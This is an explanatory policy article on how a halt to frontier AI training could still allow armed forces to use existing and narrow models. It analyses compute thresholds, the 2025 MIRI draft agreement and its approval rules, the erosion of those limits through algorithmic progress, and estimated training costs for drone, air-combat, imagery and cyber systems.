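# Halting frontier AI training while permitting military use of existing and narrow models

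## What the halt would ban and what armed forces could still do

A halt on frontier AI training would be an agreement among governments to stop the training of AI models above a set level of computation or capability. Frontier models are the most capable of the day, and a small number of companies train them on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. No such agreement exists, though campaigners and researchers have drafted several. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms committed to a slower pace. Experts assessed those commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

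A government willing to stop training ever larger models might still refuse to give up the software that helps its forces find targets, plan supplies or read intelligence. One answer is a halt with a military allowance, which would ban new frontier training but let armed forces use the models they have and train narrow systems for particular jobs. Few published drafts propose this outright. More often it follows from what a draft leaves unregulated, so a defence ministry would have to infer what it may do from rules that don't mention the military.

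### Training a model and using one

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and a training run adjusts them to make the model perform better. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, defines training as any process that optimises parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model on new examples. Writing better instructions for a model is not training, because it changes no parameters.

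The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, operations per second, which measures hardware speed. Counting FLOP also requires a rule about precision, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Under the model treaty, an inspector would use either the raw total or the total converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that less precise arithmetic does not lower the count.

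The treaty measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 990 trillion such operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 320 years to complete 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand chips would take twelve days. Real training would take longer because no cluster runs at full speed throughout.

Pre-training is a model's first large training run on broad data, and post-training is any later training that adapts or improves it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss, the usual score for pre-training, measures how well the raw model compresses text. Loss helps researchers forecast how strong the model will be when pre-training ends, but it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific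 problems. A model that finished pre-training before a halt could therefore keep gaining abilities through post-training after the halt began.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its parameters, and it needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a halt, and its plans concentrate on training because of this difference in hardware. The difference also makes any limit on military use hard to police, since a model trained in a vast data centre can run in a small room.

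Models also differ in breadth. A narrow system does one task or a few related ones. An army might train one that can only mark vehicles in drone footage. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, so an intelligence staff might use the same large language model to summarise reports, translate documents and write code. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence operations, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI-powered weapon systems that use models first developed in civilian settings.

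### Compute thresholds and capability triggers

Negotiators could set the threshold for a halt by training computation or by model ability. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which the agreement bans a training run or requires monitoring. Developers can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. Governments have already used compute thresholds for less restrictive rules. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26.

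A capability trigger is a measured ability of AI systems that brings a halt into force, such as carrying out AI research without human help. It is more directly tied to the danger. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a slower pace in terms of capability, as control over when AIs above a specified level appear.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Finding out after training is close to useless for a ban, because the parameters of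 the leading open models take up about one terabyte, as Barnett notes, and a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model.

A trigger can still give warning if negotiators set it well short of the danger. The margin would have to be wide because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

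Compute has the opposite weakness, because anyone with access can count it but the count may be a poor guide to a model's capability or risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds while others reject them as poor proxies for risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods become more efficient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that even a cap below current practice would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still advance it. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the old American reporting threshold would have missed them.

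Developers can also reach frontier performance while staying below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation than usual for inference. None of the legal thresholds it surveys accounts for inference.

Regulators have worked around these defects by using compute as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives it that role, with closer evaluation to follow for the models it catches. Under a ban, runs above the limit never happen, so there is no model to evaluate. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the most workable way to combine a compute limit with testing. The FLOP figure remains the legal limit, and an expert panel lowers it whenever tests show that a model has reached a given performance with less computation than before. They reject capability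 tests as the limit itself because testers can look only for dangers they already have in mind.

### Armed forces inside and outside the rules

Whatever the level, the agreement must specify whom it applies to. It could exempt military programmes altogether, cover everything they do with AI, or cover only their frontier training.

The third paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* fully exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Legislators kept it when they amended the article in 2026. *Recital 24* justifies this by citing the member states' responsibility for their own security and international law as the framework for defence. The closing part of the recital also exempts the military use of a system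 that a company sold for civilian purposes. Because the exemption is limited to exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, a company that sells one system to both banks and a defence ministry must still follow the Act for its civilian business.

The Council of Europe (2024) took a different approach in its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention entirely, a limit that the European Commission (2025) traces to the Council's founding statute. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption.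 However, a contributor to Verfassungsblog doubts that officials can easily tell national security from ordinary public security when they apply the EU's version of the exemption.

Neither text is a model for a halt, because both mainly govern how people supply and use AI and leave out most research and development before release, the stage a halt would have to control. A military exemption removes some coverage from such a law, but in a halt it would let the institutions with the strongest motive and the largest budgets keep training frontier models. The practical argument for an exemption is that military arms control is slow, while civilian rules could start sooner and test procedures that might later govern armed forces.

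Full coverage would put military training and use under the same limits as everyone else's. Barnett thinks controls on use would become necessary once a model existed that could cause a catastrophe directly, help build a model that could, or be modified into one. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters able to run it, many of them presumably on military sites. If states did not trust the monitoring, their last resort would be to switch chips off and let rivals check that the chips had no power.

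Frontier-only coverage lies between these positions and is the version that includes a military allowance. Barnett's own regime fits this version, since states would ban large training runs but allow inference on existing models and some runs with small budgets or narrow, safe aims. Barnett does not present these permissions as a concession to armed forces, so extending them to military use is an inference. The same is true of the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would keep current models in use and allow "safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars. Before signing, a defence ministry would want to know whether a targeting model is safe in their sense.

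### Date, size and function

Frontier-only coverage needs three separate lines.

The cutoff date seems the easiest line to draw, and it would exempt existing models, meaning those whose pre-training finished before the halt took effect. Barnett would allow inference to continue because today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous by his definition, which includes models that can substantially speed up the development of dangerous ones. The better models become at AI research before a halt begins, the weaker the case for letting every armed force keep the models it has.

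The size line is the compute threshold, which MIRI's 2025 draft sets at 10^24 FLOP. The function line separates narrow systems from general-purpose models and is the hardest to maintain. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) attempts to define the work that a slowdown should restrict. It leaves out narrow product development, but suggests restricting that too if officials find the category too hard to judge. Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect test, and would rather restrict harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI. Defence ministries would want doubtful cases to be allowed.

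A rule based on a model's function and one based on its size can give different answers about the same project. Suppose a navy trains a new model on decades of sonar recordings, solely to recognise submarines, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A proposal by the campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow this, although it does not mention armed forces, because its limits of 10^25 FLOP and 10^12 parameters apply to general systems and it expressly exempts narrow ones. A rule that applied the same compute limit to all models would stop the run. That rule is blunt, but inspectors could apply it without seeing the recordings. To apply a rule based on function, they would need to know what the model was learning, because the same chips could train a language model in the same time.

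The lines conflict in a different way when an army fine-tunes an existing language model on its own intelligence reports. The model is old and the new run is small, so the date and size lines both permit it, but the result is a general-purpose model with new military skills. However, if the agreement counts training cumulatively, as the EU's figure does, a large model's original training could already exceed the limit, which would rule out any adaptation. The If Anyone Builds It treaty classes all training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so negotiators can set a separate limit for it. A treaty with a military allowance would have to specify which line prevails when they conflict.

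### Four questions for any division

Westover and Sheffield set a useful standard for negotiators defining what the halt would ban. Reasonable experts should largely agree on whether the definition covers an activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity contributes to AI progress.

Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing a halt, observes that ease of verification generally trades off against accuracy, and the choice between a FLOP limit and a capability limit involves the same trade-off. Rivals would find compliance even harder to verify at military sites. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let others track the chips in sensitive military data centres, and even a state with nothing to hide there would have to convince its rivals of that.

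The line between banned and permitted training might not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needed 10^25 FLOP when the halt began would need about 10^23 after four years at the slower rate, or after about thirteen months at the faster one. Limits on research might slow the decline, but military laboratories working on permitted narrow systems would be among the hardest places to enforce them.

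It is unclear whether allowing military use of existing and narrow models would reassure defence establishments. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, which is a reason to make the allowance generous. But defence establishments would also consider what their rivals could still do, and each permitted military programme would give a rival another place to hide a forbidden training run.

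## The 2025 MIRI draft agreement: compute limits with approved exceptions

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft has fifteen articles, most with a commentary, and borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. No article exempts armed forces or forbids them to use AI that falls short of superintelligence, so the general rules on training runs, chips and research would determine what a defence ministry could still do.

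### What needs approval

The draft sets three limits on the size of a training run. They affect new and existing models differently, because any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

| Size of the run | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval needed | Approval needed |
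| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval needed | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, below the level that leading developers had already reached. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. They chose this threshold because they expected no dangerous model below it with the algorithms of the time, and because it left some margin for better algorithms. Training runs need approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, a level chosen so that hobbyists do not cross it by accident.

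None of these limits applies to inference. An army could keep running every model it already had, on any number of chips, as long as inspectors could monitor those chips. It could also adapt the models with further training. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP would cover about 24 billion tokens, or the text of some 180,000 books. An intelligence agency could therefore fine-tune such a model on a very large archive without telling anyone. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so an agency that reached the limit might start another run.

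The ministry would have to declare its hardware too. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility open to monitoring. Each government would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters and submit a register of where the chips are, how many there are and how they connect. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for the Technical Body to approve it. An army sending servers to a forward headquarters would have to disclose the move in advance or treat it as a security emergency, which the draft lets governments report afterwards.

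The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The team was still adjusting the threshold in August 2025, when Scher's conference talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) put it at eight. A lower threshold would catch more hidden training, but small clusters are the hardest to find.

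### Signatures from Washington and Beijing

Suppose an air force wants to train a new model on radar recordings, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under Article IV(2) it would first report the run to the Technical Body, submitting all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The Body's staff could examine the data under supervision and refuse the run if the air force held too much back. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to be present at the training site. Both would have to approve the run in writing before it began, and either could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist.

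Once training started, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and for the finished model. It could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the damage to secrecy. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the commentary lists classified data among the material that access logs should protect. These rules guard against copying, but an inspector would still remember what the files contained. For example, radar recordings indicate what a sensor can detect and at what range, and their labels would show which aircraft the air force most wants to recognise. The Technical Body would also have to share what it learned about declared runs with both the US and Chinese governments, so that each could make its own assessment.

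A third country would be in a weaker position. A French or Indian ministry would need the same two signatures for its own runs, but would have no guaranteed seat on the Council and no inspector at American and Chinese sites.

The earlier treaty text on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP limits but a more lenient procedure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Under Article IV, 30 days without a response from the agency would count as approval, although the agency could extend the period. The agency would also keep the details of a declared run confidential unless it found a violation.

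The November draft replaced this with direct control by the two leading AI powers, on the expectation that both will insist on verification based on their own analysis. This would give each more assurance about the other's declared runs, but each would have to show its main military rival what it was training. The change also weakens verification in one respect. A majority of the earlier council could have ordered an inspection of a suspected secret site, but the new Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own base.

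Under these terms, a ministry would probably design its programmes to stay under 10^22 FLOP, where Article IV(3) requires no report or approval. How much a narrow system can do within that limit depends heavily on the task.

### The exceptions

Article IV(4) lets the Technical Body authorise exceptions for driverless cars, medical technology, tests of AI safety and anything else that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. An exception could allow supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and could also create a presumption that the Body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The list does not mention military use, but a defence ministry could apply under the last category.

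The application's success would depend on the meaning of "safe". Article II defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and by that standard a missile-guidance model is safe however destructive the missile. A Director-General might still be reluctant to publicly certify a weapon as safe. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also describes the exceptions more restrictively, as covering specialised runs such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes, so a planner could not count on a broad reading.

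Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States and China could each block an exception for the other's military. Under the website treaty, an exception needed the votes of two-thirds of the fifteen members, and no single state could block it. Under the newer draft, the two governments might agree to accept one of each other's programmes. That would amount to a military allowance, but either government could still veto the next project. Even with an exception, Article IV(4) does not clearly waive the inspectors' signatures for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

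Article VIII, which restricts research, is less strict. Its second paragraph permits and encourages application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples are civilian, such as medical diagnostics, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. But the permission does not depend on who funds the research, so work on recognising ships in satellite images should qualify. Article IV would still apply, so a navy could lawfully develop a ship-recognition method but would need foreign signatures to train the resulting model with more than 10^22 FLOP.

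The earlier website treaty's *Article VIII* does not include this permission. It restricts any improvement in frontier training methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so engineers who adapted such a method to fit a model onto a drone might have broken it. The newer article restricts only improvements that would significantly advance general-purpose systems towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed to build them.

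The hardware rules would still affect armed forces. Both texts restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, because a data centre built with them could be smaller and easier to hide. The same chips would let a drone or missile run a better model on board. A defence contractor would have to ask the Technical Body's research division whether its design was restricted and, if so, whether the work could go ahead under monitoring or had to stop.

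### Why a compute limit needs a research limit

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they agree with Finke that better algorithms would keep advancing AI even under a cap on computation.

The most predictable problem for the compute limits is steady algorithmic improvement. The authors cite the bottom of Barnett's range, at which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall at the same rate, to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the authors doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

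Sudden jumps in efficiency are harder to plan for. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A discovery of that size could come with little warning during a halt. The third risk is that an approach other than deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, might need far less hardware. A system built around counting chips would then miss it.

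Newer evidence suggests that algorithms matter even more than the draft assumed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They used the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is the return on extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with a single recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

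The same figures imply that if training computation were held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year, more than half the recent frontier pace of 0.55. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap on chips used for experiments would slow the search for better algorithms. The MIRI limits would slow that search only partly, since they allow any number of small runs.

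### How fast the threshold erodes

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run of T FLOP after t years matches a run of T × r^t FLOP at the start. If r is 3, a 10^24 FLOP run after three years matches a 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run at the start. If r is 6, it matches a run of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Ho and colleagues also give a figure of ninefold, from tracking the models with the most efficient algorithms rather than the most capable ones.

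| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10^24 run matches after three years | What a 10^22 run matches after three years | Time until a 10^22 run matches an original 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold | 7.3 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |

The last column matters most to a rival's intelligence service. After about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, a military laboratory could train, without notice or approval, a model that would have broken the outright ban when the agreement began. Hidden hardware would also become more useful. The 16 chips that first needed two years to produce a model at the limit would need 27 days after three years of threefold annual gains, and about three and a half days after three years of sixfold gains.

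These figures assume that past rates continue, which the research limits are supposed to prevent. The rates are also uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no yearly fall to a fiftyfold one, and the Llama 3.1 family gave a much higher figure than the other two for reasons they could not explain. Ho and colleagues assume one rate at every scale, although efficiency might improve faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model and so benefit from the computation used to train it. Under a halt that kept existing frontier models in service, distillation would be an obvious way to get more out of a small run, so the compute limits could erode faster than these figures suggest.

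Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more states and companies pay for a 10^24 run, though it does not change what such a run can produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic gains, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year.

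The draft responds by allowing the limits to change. The Technical Body would test models trained with its approval to see what each amount of computation could now achieve. The Director-General could lower a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. To hold the ban at a constant level of capability, the Body would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years of threefold annual gains. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21, below the level where the draft now requires any approval.

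Such cuts would affect narrow military systems that had become no more dangerous. A navy that trained a ship-recognition model with 10^23 FLOP in the first year, with both signatures, could be banned from repeating the run three years later. It would then need an exception under Article IV(4) from the Council, whose members had just lowered the limit. Defence ministries would therefore have a reason to oppose each reduction, and either of the two governments on the Council could block it.

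### Whether the research limits would hold

Scher, who helped write the research rules, called verification of a research ban a pretty tough part of the plan and described the proposed methods as a kitchen-sink approach. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research, which would include many defence laboratories.

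There are few enough researchers to track in principle. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But Scher worried that the American and Chinese governments might each divert some chips to a secret project and recruit a few top scientists to run it. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence services may be unable to observe work inside military facilities, so verification would rely partly on whistleblowers. Tracking researchers would also help less if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking existing models, which would be much harder to check.

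The line between permitted and restricted research is another weak point. One reader of the draft summarised Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive work. A member of the drafting team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. The reader had suggested some rough tests, such as making developers declare a specific task, or banning any system that other researchers could copy into a new field with good results. A model that recognises armoured vehicles would pass the first test but could fail the second, because much the same design might work on medical scans.

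Westover and Sheffield want any definition of capabilities work to hold up even when companies relabel their activities to escape it. A defence laboratory would have the same motive to relabel, and it could classify the evidence. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computation as negligible, because they aim to ration the computation companies use to improve AI. MIRI's team has more reason to worry about such activities, because one discovery made with little computation could make every training run below the threshold more powerful. If MIRI is right about that, permitted military research needs close monitoring even when it uses few chips.

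### Why the draft leaves existing models in use

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving existing models alone. Developers have already published the parameters of many of them, so no agreement could stop people from running them, although it could stop large-scale retraining. Checking that nobody is creating a new model is also much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for dangerous research. Permission to run AI chips would also give states a reason to join, since non-members would lose access to chips and the equipment to make them.

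All this rests on the authors' judgement in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Like Barnett, they accept that controls would have to cover inference once a model could substantially automate AI research, and the November findings of Kinniment and colleagues suggest this point is getting closer. An agreement signed now might therefore have to restrict some of the models armed forces already use, or at least monitor their use.

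MIRI concedes that its plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, open some routes to authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. On authoritarianism, it replies that the present course is worse, since one company's success with superintelligence could leave as few as one to ten people in control of it. The last two drawbacks matter most to defence ministries. MIRI thinks a unilateral American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which suggests that the Pentagon would be giving up only months of advantage. The harm from leaked information is harder to estimate, and Article VII is meant to reduce the risk by allowing less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

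A critic could object that the draft leaves too much hardware in place, because the chips that run permitted models can also train forbidden ones. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 10,000 would do so in just over one day. Destroying the chips and closing the factories could lengthen breakout to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, provided that verification was strong and governments were willing to enforce the rules. A military allowance makes their position harder to defend, because some of the remaining chips would be where verification is weakest.

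The allowance would also end if a state left. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip threshold. Its armed forces would lose the hardware that ran their existing large models at a time when the state was telling its rivals that the agreement threatened its supreme interests. A ministry might therefore hesitate to build essential systems on these chips, or it might leave some of them unregistered.

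Whether defence planners would accept the ban depends largely on whether they share Scher's view of superintelligence. In his 2025 talk, he said that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that its makers failed to control would kill them too. A defence ministry that believed this would lose little by accepting the ban. But Scher and colleagues also write that whoever built a superintelligence that shared its makers' goals might gain unrivalled military power. A general who thought that outcome likely would see the ban as a serious sacrifice, and permission to keep using 2025 models would not make up for it.

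## Narrow military systems: how much computation they need and where narrow ends

Under the MIRI draft, an armed force could train a new model with up to 10^22 FLOP without seeking permission. That is far more than a drone's target recogniser needs, but a large model for satellite imagery could need that much for a single pass through its training images. Systems that do broader jobs tend to need more computation and to be harder to classify as narrow or not.

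### A drone's target recogniser

Small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to their pilot, which jamming often breaks on the final approach. With terminal guidance, the operator chooses a target on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI-enabled navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can often destroy a target that used to take eight or nine. The report is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic, and Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

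Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, because the models must run on cheap chips aboard the drone and need frequent retraining as the enemy changes its camouflage. Ukraine's military ordered only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. For 2025 it wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought, or about a million, according to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025) by the analyst who wrote the CSIS report.

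Public recognisers give a good idea of the training cost. Ultralytics, the company behind the open-source YOLOv8 family, lists 257.8 billion FLOP for its largest version to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels. Training costs about three times as much per image, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. *Numbat* (2026), which documents the training of a medium-sized recogniser of the same design, puts the backward step at 113 milliseconds and the forward step at 51. That run went 500 times through the 118,287 training photographs of COCO, a standard public collection. The developers of *YOLOv12* (2025) used 600 passes, so 500 is a typical number. For the largest YOLOv8 model, the sum is:

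2.578 × 10^11 FLOP × 3 × 118,287 images × 500 passes ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/200 of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and less than 1/20,000 of the level at which it bans new models. A single H100 at full speed would do that much computation in 13 hours. The medium-sized recogniser took 9.6 days to train on three gaming graphics cards, which used at most 140 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Its accuracy came within 1.3% of the published score for its type.

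Military images are often larger than COCO's, but this makes little difference. The largest YOLOv8 model for aerial photographs needs 673.8 billion FLOP to process an image, so an army would need about ten million labelled images, at 500 passes each, to reach 10^22 FLOP in training. A treaty could therefore leave target recognisers alone without deciding whether they are narrow. Inspectors would also have little chance of finding the training hardware, which can be far below the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

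This margin would shrink if officials kept lowering the limits to offset better algorithms. If they cut the 10^22 limit sixfold each year, after about three years it would equal the computation used to train this recogniser. Recognisers might also need less computation to train over time, but the sixfold estimate comes from language models and may not apply to recognisers.

### An air-combat agent trained in simulation

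In 2019 and 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams taught AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in close combat. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final. Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The trials fed into Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme intended to let software handle the manoeuvres while the pilot directs several aircraft.

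*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up in the trials. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulator that rewarded it for getting an opponent in its sights. An opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away, inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose, lost health at a rate of (3000 − d)/2500 per second, where d is the distance in feet. An untrained agent rarely reaches that position and might never learn from this reward alone, so the team used expert knowledge to design rewards for intermediate steps. They trained three control networks for different situations, then another network to switch among them.

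The Lockheed agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, but the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position and speed, without the noise of a real sensor. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that DARPA's acting deputy director said the tools were ready for weapons designers. Pope and colleagues, however, thought such algorithms needed to earn more trust before wide use in defence. ACE culminated in live flights with full-scale aircraft.

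The agent is about as narrow as a learned system can be. It takes in flight data and sets four controls 50 times a second. Each control network has a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons between its inputs and outputs. If it has about 50 inputs and outputs, it would have about 600,000 parameters. By the last section's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training example, 10^22 FLOP would be enough to train five of these networks at once on more than 300,000 years of simulated flight. Running the simulator would require additional computation, and a treaty would have to specify whether that counts.

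Training a narrow agent can still take a great deal of computation, because a simulator can generate unlimited practice games. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey for Epoch AI, reports that the first two models to pass 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go and published in 2017. An air force might need a training run of similar size to build one agent that directs a whole squadron.

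### A large model for satellite imagery

An analyst who only wants to count aircraft on a runway can use a recogniser much like the drone's. Ultralytics tested its models on DOTA, a public collection of aerial photographs, and scored them on how many objects they found and how many false alarms they raised. The largest model does about 31 times as much arithmetic per image as the smallest, but scored only 81.4 out of 100, compared with 78.0 for the smallest.

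An intelligence agency might still want a much larger model. It could take an archive of unlabelled images, hide parts of each one and train the model to fill in the gaps. The model would learn what roads, ships and buildings look like, and analysts could then adapt it to many tasks with only a few labelled examples. Because nobody has to label the archive first, the training set can be as large as the archive.

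Suppose the model has 5 billion parameters and learns from 500 million images, each divided into 1,024 patches that it treats like words. By the same rule of thumb, one pass through the archive takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The run would need American and Chinese approval under the MIRI draft, and it would reach the draft's ban threshold after about 65 passes. A model with 22 billion parameters, the size of Google's image model ViT-22B, would reach that threshold after about 15 passes. An agency could shrink the model or use fewer images, but would presumably lose some of the breadth that made the project attractive.

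### Cyber agents and multi-purpose robots

A cyber agent looks for weaknesses in software and, in offensive use, exploits them. It reads code, runs commands and uses error messages to revise its next attempt. Developers usually start with a general-purpose language model, connect it to tools such as a command line, and may train it further on hacking exercises. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, systems that combined commercial language models with older bug-finding tools found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

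The training computation for a cyber agent depends on whether the count includes the underlying model. The extra training on hacking exercises could stay below 10^22 FLOP, but the underlying model may have taken several hundred times as much, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The extra training can be this small only because a general-purpose model already exists. An armed force that kept its existing models during a halt could therefore keep its cyber agents and improve them through post-training.

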